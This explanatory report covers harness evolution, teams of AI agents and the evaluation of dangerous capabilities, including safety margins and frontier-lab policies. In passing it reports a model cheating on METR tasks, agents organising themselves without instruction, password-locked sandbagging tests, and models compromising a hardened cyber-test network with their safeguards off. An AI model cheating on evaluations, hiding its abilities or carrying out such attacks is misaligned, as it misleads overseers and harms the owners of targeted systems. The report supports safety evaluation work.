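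The gains on new material were uneven. In text classification, the best evolved harness scored 48.6% on questions kept out of the search, 7.7 points above the best harness designed by people, while using less than a quarter as much context. On nine new datasets, its lead was 2.9 points. In mathematics, a harness that looks up similar solved problems raised average accuracy on 200 new problems from 34.1% to 38.8%. But ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%, so most of that gain didn't need an evolved harness.

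On Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the evolved harness, up from 74.7% with the better of the two harnesses the search started from. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6% with a new harness that Opus wrote, about two points above its previous best. That is still 20 points below the lowest score listed for Opus in any harness.

### The same budget spent on more attempts

The Terminal-Bench results have two weaknesses. Both teams tuned their harnesses on the same 89 tasks they used for the final score, and a harness chosen for scoring highest among many usually owes part of its score to luck. The loops also attempted each task many times, which can raise a score without any improvement in the harness.

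Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, checked for both problems. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. They compared four methods, each with five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts in the unchanged harness and selects one. Sequential refinement makes the attempts one after another, each building on the last. Harness evolution uses Lin and colleagues' loop to improve one harness for all the tasks, while harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task.

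| Method | No test results available | Solved at least once in five attempts, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When the agents had no test results, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt in the starting harness, which scored about 68%. GPT-5.4's score fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. Parallel sampling did best on average, even though the model had to choose among its own five answers.

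Every method in the table solved many more tasks when it had access to test results, but repeated attempts account for most of the increase from harness evolution. A single attempt in the best evolved harness scored only 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the starting harness in those runs. Wang and colleagues compare that 69.7% with 82.0% for parallel sampling, which exaggerates the difference because the sampling score counts the best of five attempts, selected using the tests. It is fairer to compare harness evolution's 79.0% with sampling's 82.0%.

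They also evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used ten others to choose the best one, and tested it on the remaining 34. On average it scored 63.2%, the same as the starting harness. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, and GPT-5.4 stayed the same.

This is good evidence against large general gains on this benchmark, but it can't exclude small ones, because one task out of 34 changes the score by almost three points. The loop also ran for less time than in the original experiment, which had ten rounds with at least two attempts at each task. The criticism about testing on the training tasks doesn't apply to the classification and mathematics results in *Meta-Harness*, where the final questions were new.

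The cost comparison also depends on how long someone will use the harness. Parallel sampling costs five times as much on every future task, while a company pays for a better harness once. Over thousands of similar tasks, even a modest improvement could justify the cost of the search, if it carries over to tasks the loop has not tried.

### Why rewriting helps more in games

On ARC-AGI-3, which scores both progress and efficiency, Wang and colleagues found much larger gains. They started with VISTA, a strong harness for visual games, and removed its ability to revise its memory. The agent could take 2,000 actions, and they compared playing on in this fixed harness with letting the agent rewrite parts of it along the way. The average scores on the 25 public games were:

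| What the agent can rewrite | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The full version raised both models' scores by about 80%. The agents wrote themselves tools for comparing two frames of a game, linking its states and marking routes. With Opus, the score rose in 19 games and fell in four. The gains were smaller on EdgeBench, whose games and simulators include NetHack and a theme park simulator. Over 12 hours, rewriting the harness raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

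The difference from Terminal-Bench has several likely causes. Wang and colleagues point out that agents already solve most Terminal-Bench tasks, and usually need only a command line and a basic prompt to do so. The remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning, which a new harness doesn't improve. The models may also have been trained on similar tasks. A new game has unfamiliar rules that the agent must discover and keep track of, so a suitable memory or tool can help a lot.

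Games also give frequent feedback, so an agent that writes a bad note or a useless tool soon finds that it isn't making progress. On Terminal-Bench without test results, the agent could rely only on its own judgment, and its edits could make things worse. The same problem limited EURISKO, whose user supplied the judgment it lacked.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of methods. For the games, Wang and colleagues used harness scaling, which adapts the harness to one task at a time. On Terminal-Bench, this method also did much better than evolving one harness for all tasks. In the games, they compared it only with sequential play, not with parallel sampling. They also limited ARC-AGI-3 runs by the number of game actions, so an agent could use extra computation between moves to write tools. The 80% gain therefore shows that an agent can adapt its harness to a new game, but not that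 the adapted harness would be better for the next one.

### A model that writes harnesses

In *JIT-Agent* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights reads each task and writes a harness for it, and a different model then does the work in that harness. "JIT" stands for "just in time". Every harness has the same four modules, for memory, planning, actions and tool selection, which makes it easier to generate code that runs.

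The developers trained the writer in three stages. It first learned from harnesses written by a stronger model, then from examples of that model repairing broken harnesses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded harnesses that did better than earlier designs for the task, with a smaller reward for saving time and money. The writer's weights stay fixed during use, but it can save successful harnesses and consult them later.

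Over nine benchmarks, these harnesses raised the average score of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, from 74.1 to 81.8, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 66.7 to 75.5. Those gains are measured against each model's default harness, and other existing harnesses could provide some of the improvement. On xBench-DeepSearch, a test of online research, DeepSeek scored 70.1 with its default harness, 78.0 with an existing harness called NanoBot and 82.0 with JIT-Agent. On AgentIF, a test of everyday office work, Claude Code beat JIT-Agent by 66.9 to 63.8. JIT-Agent had a clearer advantage in token use, using the fewest tokens in all six comparisons with fixed harnesses.

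Adding JIT-Agent to a system also adds the writer's weights, so the improvement isn't strictly a capability burst. The distinction matters less to someone who already has the writer and can attach it to any model in minutes. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) makes the distinction even less clear by training a single model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness.

### Can the loop accelerate?

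None of these experiments shows a loop that gets faster as it goes. A simple model helps to explain what that would require. Suppose the weights allow some best possible score on a set of tasks, and each round closes a share f of the remaining distance to it. After n rounds, the share of the original distance still left is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

Ten rounds close 65% of the distance if f is 10%, and 89% if f is 20%. A better improver raises f, so the system gets near its best possible score sooner, but that score doesn't change. To keep accelerating, the loop would also have to raise the best possible score, perhaps by writing tools that do part of the model's work. The agents in the games did some of this. There may also be no best possible score, since no experiment has found a hard ceiling.

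The speed of the loop also depends on the model. Lee and colleagues believe their method became practical only around early 2026, after a large improvement in coding agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that current models may not be capable enough to revise a whole harness well. If so, a better base model speeds up the upper layer in two ways, by doing each task better and by writing better harnesses.

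### When a team helps

A team of agents can work on several parts of a job at once and check one another's results, but its members have to spend time and tokens communicating. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when this pays off. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, each model alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. The teams were:

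- independent, where agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them;
- centralized, where a lead agent assigns the work and checks it;
- decentralized, where agents debate until they agree;
- hybrid, where agents have a lead but can also talk directly to each other.

All versions had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. A team's members therefore had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The last two columns below show the change relative to the single agent's success rate.

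| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

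Using a team had almost no effect on average (−0.3%), but the effect varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read the news about a merger while another studies the official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks and crafting. A team split the same job among one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. Only the crafting agent was necessary, and the messages among the agents used up the budget.

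Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, while the team needs just as much coordination. This rule matched the results in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two programming tests. But it only partly fits the table, because the best WorkBench team improved on a strong single agent. The largest losses were on Minecraft, where the steps also have to be done in order, so the single agent's high success rate may not be the reason the teams failed. With only six benchmarks, it's hard to separate these explanations. The statistical term behind the 45% figure is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

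The small budget limits what the study can tell us about larger projects. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents n, at roughly

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents, the formula gives 157 turns, compared with an average of 7.2 for one agent working alone. Divided evenly, 4,800 tokens would give the single agent about 670 per turn and the team about 30, which is too few for much reasoning or communication. A project that can use millions of tokens doesn't face the same restriction. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the applications, though, and total token use kept rising as the team grew.

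A strong lead did not make up for weak workers. Kim and colleagues tested centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus, mixing strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, strong workers with a weak lead did better than weak workers with a strong lead. This fits the claim that the base model limits what scaffolding can achieve, since the workers carry out the steps that produce the team's result.

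### Two very long proofs

Teams of agents have completed much larger projects than those in these experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math (2026) announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had written a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

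Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had to express existing arguments in a form that a computer could check. This work suits a team unusually well because a long proof breaks into smaller results, called lemmas. Once the computer has accepted a lemma, other agents can rely on it without rereading its proof, and an agent that fails on one lemma doesn't spoil the others. Checked lemmas are like Hora's subassemblies in Simon's parable. Someone still has to state the right lemmas, because a correct proof of the wrong statement doesn't help the rest of the project.

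We can't tell from the published times how much of the success came from organization, computing or better models. Organization clearly saved time. If all agents are equally productive, two dozen of them do as much work in 24 days as one does in 576. But this doesn't show that a team can prove something a single agent never could.

A large team also uses far more computing than one agent in the same period, and comparisons often don't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of the extra computing. Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which one model working alone produced a broken video game in 20 minutes for $9. In a harness with several agents, the same model produced a working game in six hours for $200. The team took 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much, so we can't tell whether a single agent would have succeeded with the same time and money.

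New models probably account for a large part of the two proofs. Lean and software for running teams of agents existed years earlier, but no team had finished a project of this size. If organization and more computing had been enough, an older model could have done it. This argument isn't conclusive, because companies have also gotten better at organizing agents and can afford more computing. A direct test would be to give one agent the team's total budget, then run the same team with an older model, both on the same theorem.

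People set up and directed both of these teams. But METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI test the month before had organized themselves without being told to.

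## Testing for dangerous abilities when the harness can change

If agents can organize themselves during a test, the system at the end may differ from the one the evaluator set up. More often, the harness changes after the test, when other people use the model. Either way, the evaluator has to judge many arrangements from a test of one.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose a company will treat a model as dangerous if any agent built on it can complete a share D of some set of hard tasks. The company tests model M in harness H₀ with budget B₀. The score is a lower bound on the best that anyone could get from the same weights:

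C(M, H₀, B₀) ≤ max C(M, H, B).

If the score is D or higher, that settles the question, because finding a worse harness doesn't take the ability away. If the score is lower, the company can call the model safe only if it also has an upper bound:

max C(M, H, B) < D.

The company needs a reason, beyond the test, to believe that the elicitation gap is smaller than the distance between its score and D.

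The limit claim could provide that reason, but its strength depends on which version of the claim is true. A hard ceiling would be the most useful version, though no experiment has found one. If an evaluator knew that no harness could lift a model's score above 30%, they would know that the model would stay below a danger line of 50% with any future harness.

A threshold gives a narrower assurance. A harness will fail if it leaves the model alone to do a step that the model nearly always gets wrong. An evaluator can test that step separately and, if the model fails it, rule out every harness that depends on it. Someone may still build a harness that avoids the step. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did badly when it had to write a whole plan in advance, but much better when it could revise the plan.

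Harnesses help better models more in some comparisons and less in others. An allowance carried over from an earlier model may therefore be too small or larger than necessary, so the evaluator has to measure the gain again for each model.

The finding that the stronger of two models usually stays ahead when both have good harnesses also supports a weaker inference. If many skilled people have failed to get a strong model to do something, a weaker model probably can't do it either. This helps evaluators assess older and smaller models, but not the strongest one, which usually worries them most.

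### How evaluators look for the best performance

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to try several harnesses. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own harness. It then tried OpenAI's Codex harness and a simple one that compacted its history automatically. Both seemed to do worse, and the estimate with Codex was under an hour, although METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks. METR also checked that its tasks were hard enough to measure a better agent. It calculated a time horizon of about ten hours for an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task.

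Evaluators can also raise the token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction so the models could keep track of long histories. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones in the same type of harness.

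Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, so the gain is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would reach 50% at about 660 million tokens. AISI's average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, so a 660-million-token run might cost about $130. That may be expensive for an evaluator who needs many runs on many tasks, but an attacker may need only one success.

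The trend may well flatten before then, and it may not hold outside cybersecurity. On software tasks, METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. AISI also cautions that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost usually falls at first, because very short runs rarely succeed, and later rises as the agent spends tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical. A well-funded attacker may be willing to pay more per success, so this budget isn't an upper bound.

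Fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, is another way to elicit an ability. It changes the weights, but safety evaluators still have reason to use it because anyone with the weights can do the same. It can teach a model to use an unfamiliar tool, or stop it from refusing tasks, which matters because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it.

Evaluators can also check their own methods by training a copy of the model to do badly at something it can do well, unless the prompt contains a password. A second team, which doesn't know the password, then tries to recover the ability. If this team fails, its methods would probably miss abilities in real evaluations too. Success is less informative, because an ability hidden by a little training may be easier to recover than one that depends on a harness nobody has thought of.

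Finally, an outside evaluator can ask the developer, who usually knows the model best. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool it knew would drastically improve performance. METR assumed this was true and did not verify it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication.

### One model at 33% and 62%

The effort put into a harness can make a very large difference to a model's score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public harness known to use it, the model solved 62.2%. The researchers note that the best harnesses tend to use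 more computing and to build in knowledge of the test, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and for retrying.

Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, one for simple harnesses and one for the best available. They first projected how highly people would rate future models in side-by-side comparisons, then predicted test scores from those ratings. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected agents to score 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best. They expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with good harnesses but not until January 2028 with simple ones, so better harnesses seemed to bring that score almost two years sooner.

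The forecast for simple harnesses was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 76.8% of the problems with the very simple mini-SWE-agent harness, less than a percentage point below its best result in the survey by Guo and colleagues. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress could be faster than they predicted because their method left out models trained to reason at length. Better training seems to have provided much of the improvement that once came from elaborate harnesses on this test.

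A safety evaluator who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the simple harness would have missed almost half of what the model could do. But anyone who expected the same gap in later models would have overestimated how much a better harness could add to them.

Academic research has a similar problem, made worse by its use of old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and, for 12,668 of them, compared the tested model with the best one available at the time. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier version of the audit, with 4,766 papers, found a gap of 10.85 points.

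The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the dates of their tests, so the researchers had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The index measures differences between models, so it doesn't measure how much a better harness would have helped.

The audit has more direct evidence about missing details. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. A policymaker who reads that AI can't do something may therefore be reading a weak lower bound on what an old model could do. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

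### Measuring what a model tends to do

Many safety tests measure a model's tendencies, such as giving biased answers or flattering the user, rather than its abilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether harnesses affect those scores too. Six leading models answered questions about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and needless refusals. They answered both directly and in three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored evaluations.

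On average, the effects on safety were small compared with those on ability. ReAct and a harness with several agents each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. A third harness, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, which usually removed the multiple-choice options. The copies then answered a different kind of question from the one on the test, and another step turned their answers into a choice.

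Changing the question format had a similar or larger effect. When Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on most tests. The two forms also used different scoring methods, so the difference doesn't show that the models became more or less safe.

The effects on some individual models were much larger than the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that puts a model in a new harness therefore can't assume the model will behave the same just because the average change across models is small.

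None of this puts a limit on dangerous abilities. A harness that leaves a model's answers about bias unchanged may still help it complete a long task it would otherwise abandon.

### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cybersecurity test so far, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier test networks, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. Experts had reviewed the security design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI took five months to build the network and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

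AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its own, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

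All three models faced the same network, so the difference between models probably explains most of the contrast in results. More spending can't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra, because it used less time and money. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's failure is therefore good evidence that it is weaker, but not that it can't do the task.

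The setup made the task easier in absolute terms. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. They began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold in the network, and no security team was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't apply to the publicly available versions. The results are a lower bound on what the models can do inside such a network, and AISI plans to test entry from outside separately.

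Time limits can exaggerate one model's lead over another. More than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took at least 42 hours. If an evaluator had stopped every run after a day, GPT-6 Astra would have failed most of them, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half. The newer model would seem to have gained a new ability, when it had mainly become faster.

Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." AISI then found that the same model compromised a hardened network every time. Both findings could be correct if Irregular's targets were harder, or if AISI's configuration error explains the model's success. But treating Irregular's result as an upper bound on the model's abilities would have led to a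 wrong prediction about Zero Energy.

### Working out a margin

If evaluators can't find the best possible harness, they can add a safety margin to allow for it. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a "safety buffer" in 2023. They said a company should restrict a model if later improvements are likely to make it dangerous, even if it isn't dangerous yet. The improvement methods they surveyed cost less than 10% as much as the original training to set up, and often less than 0.1%, so many people who could never train a leading model could still improve one.

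Suppose a model completes 20% of the tasks in an evaluation, and the company considers 50% dangerous. The odds of success are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A harness that multiplies the odds by 2.3 raises them to 0.575, which is a success rate of

0.575/(1 + 0.575) = 36.5%.

A harness that multiplies the odds by 4 raises them to 1, which is a probability of 50%. So the company's 30-point margin is enough for the weaker harness but not for the stronger one.

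Both factors are realistic. In Guo and colleagues' collection, the best harness for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 2.3 times the odds of the worst. The two results in Pimpale and colleagues' comparison differ by a factor of 3.3. The 28-point gap that Starace found for Claude Opus 4.7 corresponds to a factor of about 4.

| Measured score | Odds × 2.3 | Odds × 3.3 | Odds × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
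| 10% | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| 20% | 37% | 45% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 59% | 63% |

The right factor depends on how much work the evaluator has already done. These factors come from comparing a poor or simple harness with a good one, so they are probably too large for someone who has already tried several good harnesses. They may be too small for an unfamiliar task, since some of the jumps on ARC-AGI-3 were much larger. There is no good reason to expect a factor from programming or web research to hold for a different and more dangerous task.

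Sampling error also reduces the margin. If the model's 20% score comes from ten successes in 50 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 33%. A harness that multiplies the odds of success by 2.3 would then raise that rate to 53%, past the danger line. A danger line based on single attempts is also too high if attackers can retry.

Forecasting how the factor will grow over time is harder still. Eli and Joel, working with the organization SaferAI, tried to extend Davidson and colleagues' estimates into a trend. They concluded that there was too little data and that researchers needed to run new experiments, particularly on how well different improvements combine. They also recommended measuring dangerous abilities directly, because an average gain on ordinary tests may not apply to them.

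METR used a different kind of margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI might develop in the following six months, including new models as well as new harnesses. METR combined the uncertainty in the model's time horizon with the uncertainty in how fast horizons had been growing, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that the kinds of catastrophe it was considering would require agents with a horizon of more than 20 hours, so it judged the risk to be low.

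This argument relies on the trend continuing. It also relies on METR's view that agents do better on tests than in real work. If so, a test score is a rough upper bound on practical ability. A new harness could undermine that by making agents more dependable in real work without raising their test scores much.

By June 2026, the measurement had become too uncertain to support such a margin. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The model had cheated on some tasks, and once METR discarded those attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. A horizon of 71 hours would far exceed the cautious forecast for two months earlier, but the interval is too wide to tell whether progress was that fast. METR did not consider the figure a robust measurement, and used other test results and the long-term trend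 to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

### What company policies and EU rules ask for

Leading developers have written policies on when to test for dangerous abilities and what to do about the results. They revise these policies often, so the date of each version matters.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set two triggers for a full new assessment. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The other was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The second trigger applied even if the company had trained nothing new. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. A major improvement in harnesses could therefore arrive a month after a test and not trigger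 a new one for another five months. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now commits to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluators should use the best harnesses available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They should treat the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A significant change in how people can use a model, such as the release of its weights, can require a new assessment. The framework doesn't set a numerical margin.

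OpenAI applied similar reasoning before it released GPT-6 Astra. The highest cybersecurity level in the framework, "Critical", includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Early tests did not establish that Astra had reached this level, but OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, as it should, because tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities. OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower because Sol failed to complete such attacks in tests. Sol's failure on Zero Energy is consistent with that rating.

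Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions rely on early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below the dangerous level, so that a model triggers an alert before reaching it. They also call for giving the model suitable scaffolding during tests. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is a safety margin like the one in the example above, but the framework leaves its size to the company's judgment.

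The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is the most explicit about gains that come after testing. Signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, and to leave a safety margin for abilities the tests missed and for later improvements. They must also update their report to the AI Office if new tools or a larger inference budget materially change what a model can do. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months.

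None of these texts gives a size for the margin that should be allowed for better harnesses. The gains vary so much between tasks that a single number would probably be wrong for most of them. But a company could publish the margin it assumed, how it chose it, and which harnesses and budgets it had tried. Outsiders could then check the assumption when a better harness appeared.

### Weights that nobody can recall

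Regular retesting is useful only if the developer can act on the results. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards, restrict who uses it or withdraw it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses those options. Users can remove many of the safeguards built into the model and run their copies where nobody can monitor them.

The margin for open weights therefore has to last much longer. If a closed model is due for a new test in six months, its margin has to cover six months of progress in harnesses. For an open model, the margin has to cover everything people might build while the weights remain in use, including gains from fine-tuning and cheaper computing. Eli and Joel argue that any risk assessment of open, stolen or leaked weights should include improvements made after training.

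AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released during most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The best open model tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched the four-months-older Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

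AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities, so it believes its results are slightly too low. It also says it can't tell whether a model that stops partway through a long simulation lacks the technical skill for the next step or fails to keep track of a long plan. The distinction matters for the safety margin because a better memory or a separate planner might fix the planning problem in models whose weights are already public, while a lack of skill would more likely require a better model or a specialized tool. Testing the next step separately, with everything the model needs in its context window, would help tell the two apart.

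The delay gives defenders time to prepare. If it stayed the same, open models as capable as the Astra models would appear in the first half of 2027. But AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the large recent jumps in closed ones.

### How much ability remains unused

How much this matters depends on whether current models have a lot of unused ability that better harnesses could bring out. Researchers disagree, partly because they have different tasks in mind.

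METR's experience supports those who doubt that there is a large reserve. METR worked hard on harnesses for its own tasks, and they beat many commercial ones of the time, but this effort yielded little compared with waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. If that is typical, even the best harness available in three years might add less ability to an old model than the next model would bring. METR's finding that neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat its own simple harnesses also fits this view, as does the strong performance of mini-SWE-agent. If the view is right, evaluators should worry mainly about new models, and a modest margin is enough for existing ones.

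One reply is that METR put little work into its harnesses by industry standards. Starace notes that for its main paper on time horizons, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering work on harnesses for two models, and less on the others. Companies that sell coding agents put in far more work, and a government could too. Another reply is that these companies design their harnesses for working with a person, so METR's tests may underestimate what the same engineers could build for an attacker.

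Comparing the gain from a better harness with the gain from waiting for a better model is the right way to predict when the world will have a certain ability. It offers less reassurance to someone deciding whether to publish a particular set of weights, who needs to know how much those weights could gain. Even a gain that is small next to six months of progress can take a model past a danger threshold.

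The evidence for a reserve is strongest where the old harness was poor, the task was unfamiliar or the budget was small. ARC-AGI-3 combines the first two, and AISI's results with larger budgets are an example of the third. Pimpale and colleagues expected the gap between simple and advanced harnesses in January 2026 to be 11 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. They suggested that the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into harnesses for it. If so, the smaller gap is not a sign that models were near their limit.

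The gains from reinforcement learning suggest that pretraining leaves a different set of abilities unused. A developer can bring out these abilities, as can anyone with open weights and enough computing power, but a customer who can only write a new harness cannot.

An evaluator who makes little effort to settle the question may give false assurance, but publishing a much better harness also gives it to attackers. Evaluators can reduce this second risk by working privately and publishing only the scores. They could also measure the reserve directly by keeping older models and testing them again. If AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy every few months with the best harness and budget then available, any improvement on this safety-relevant task would have come without a change to the model's weights.
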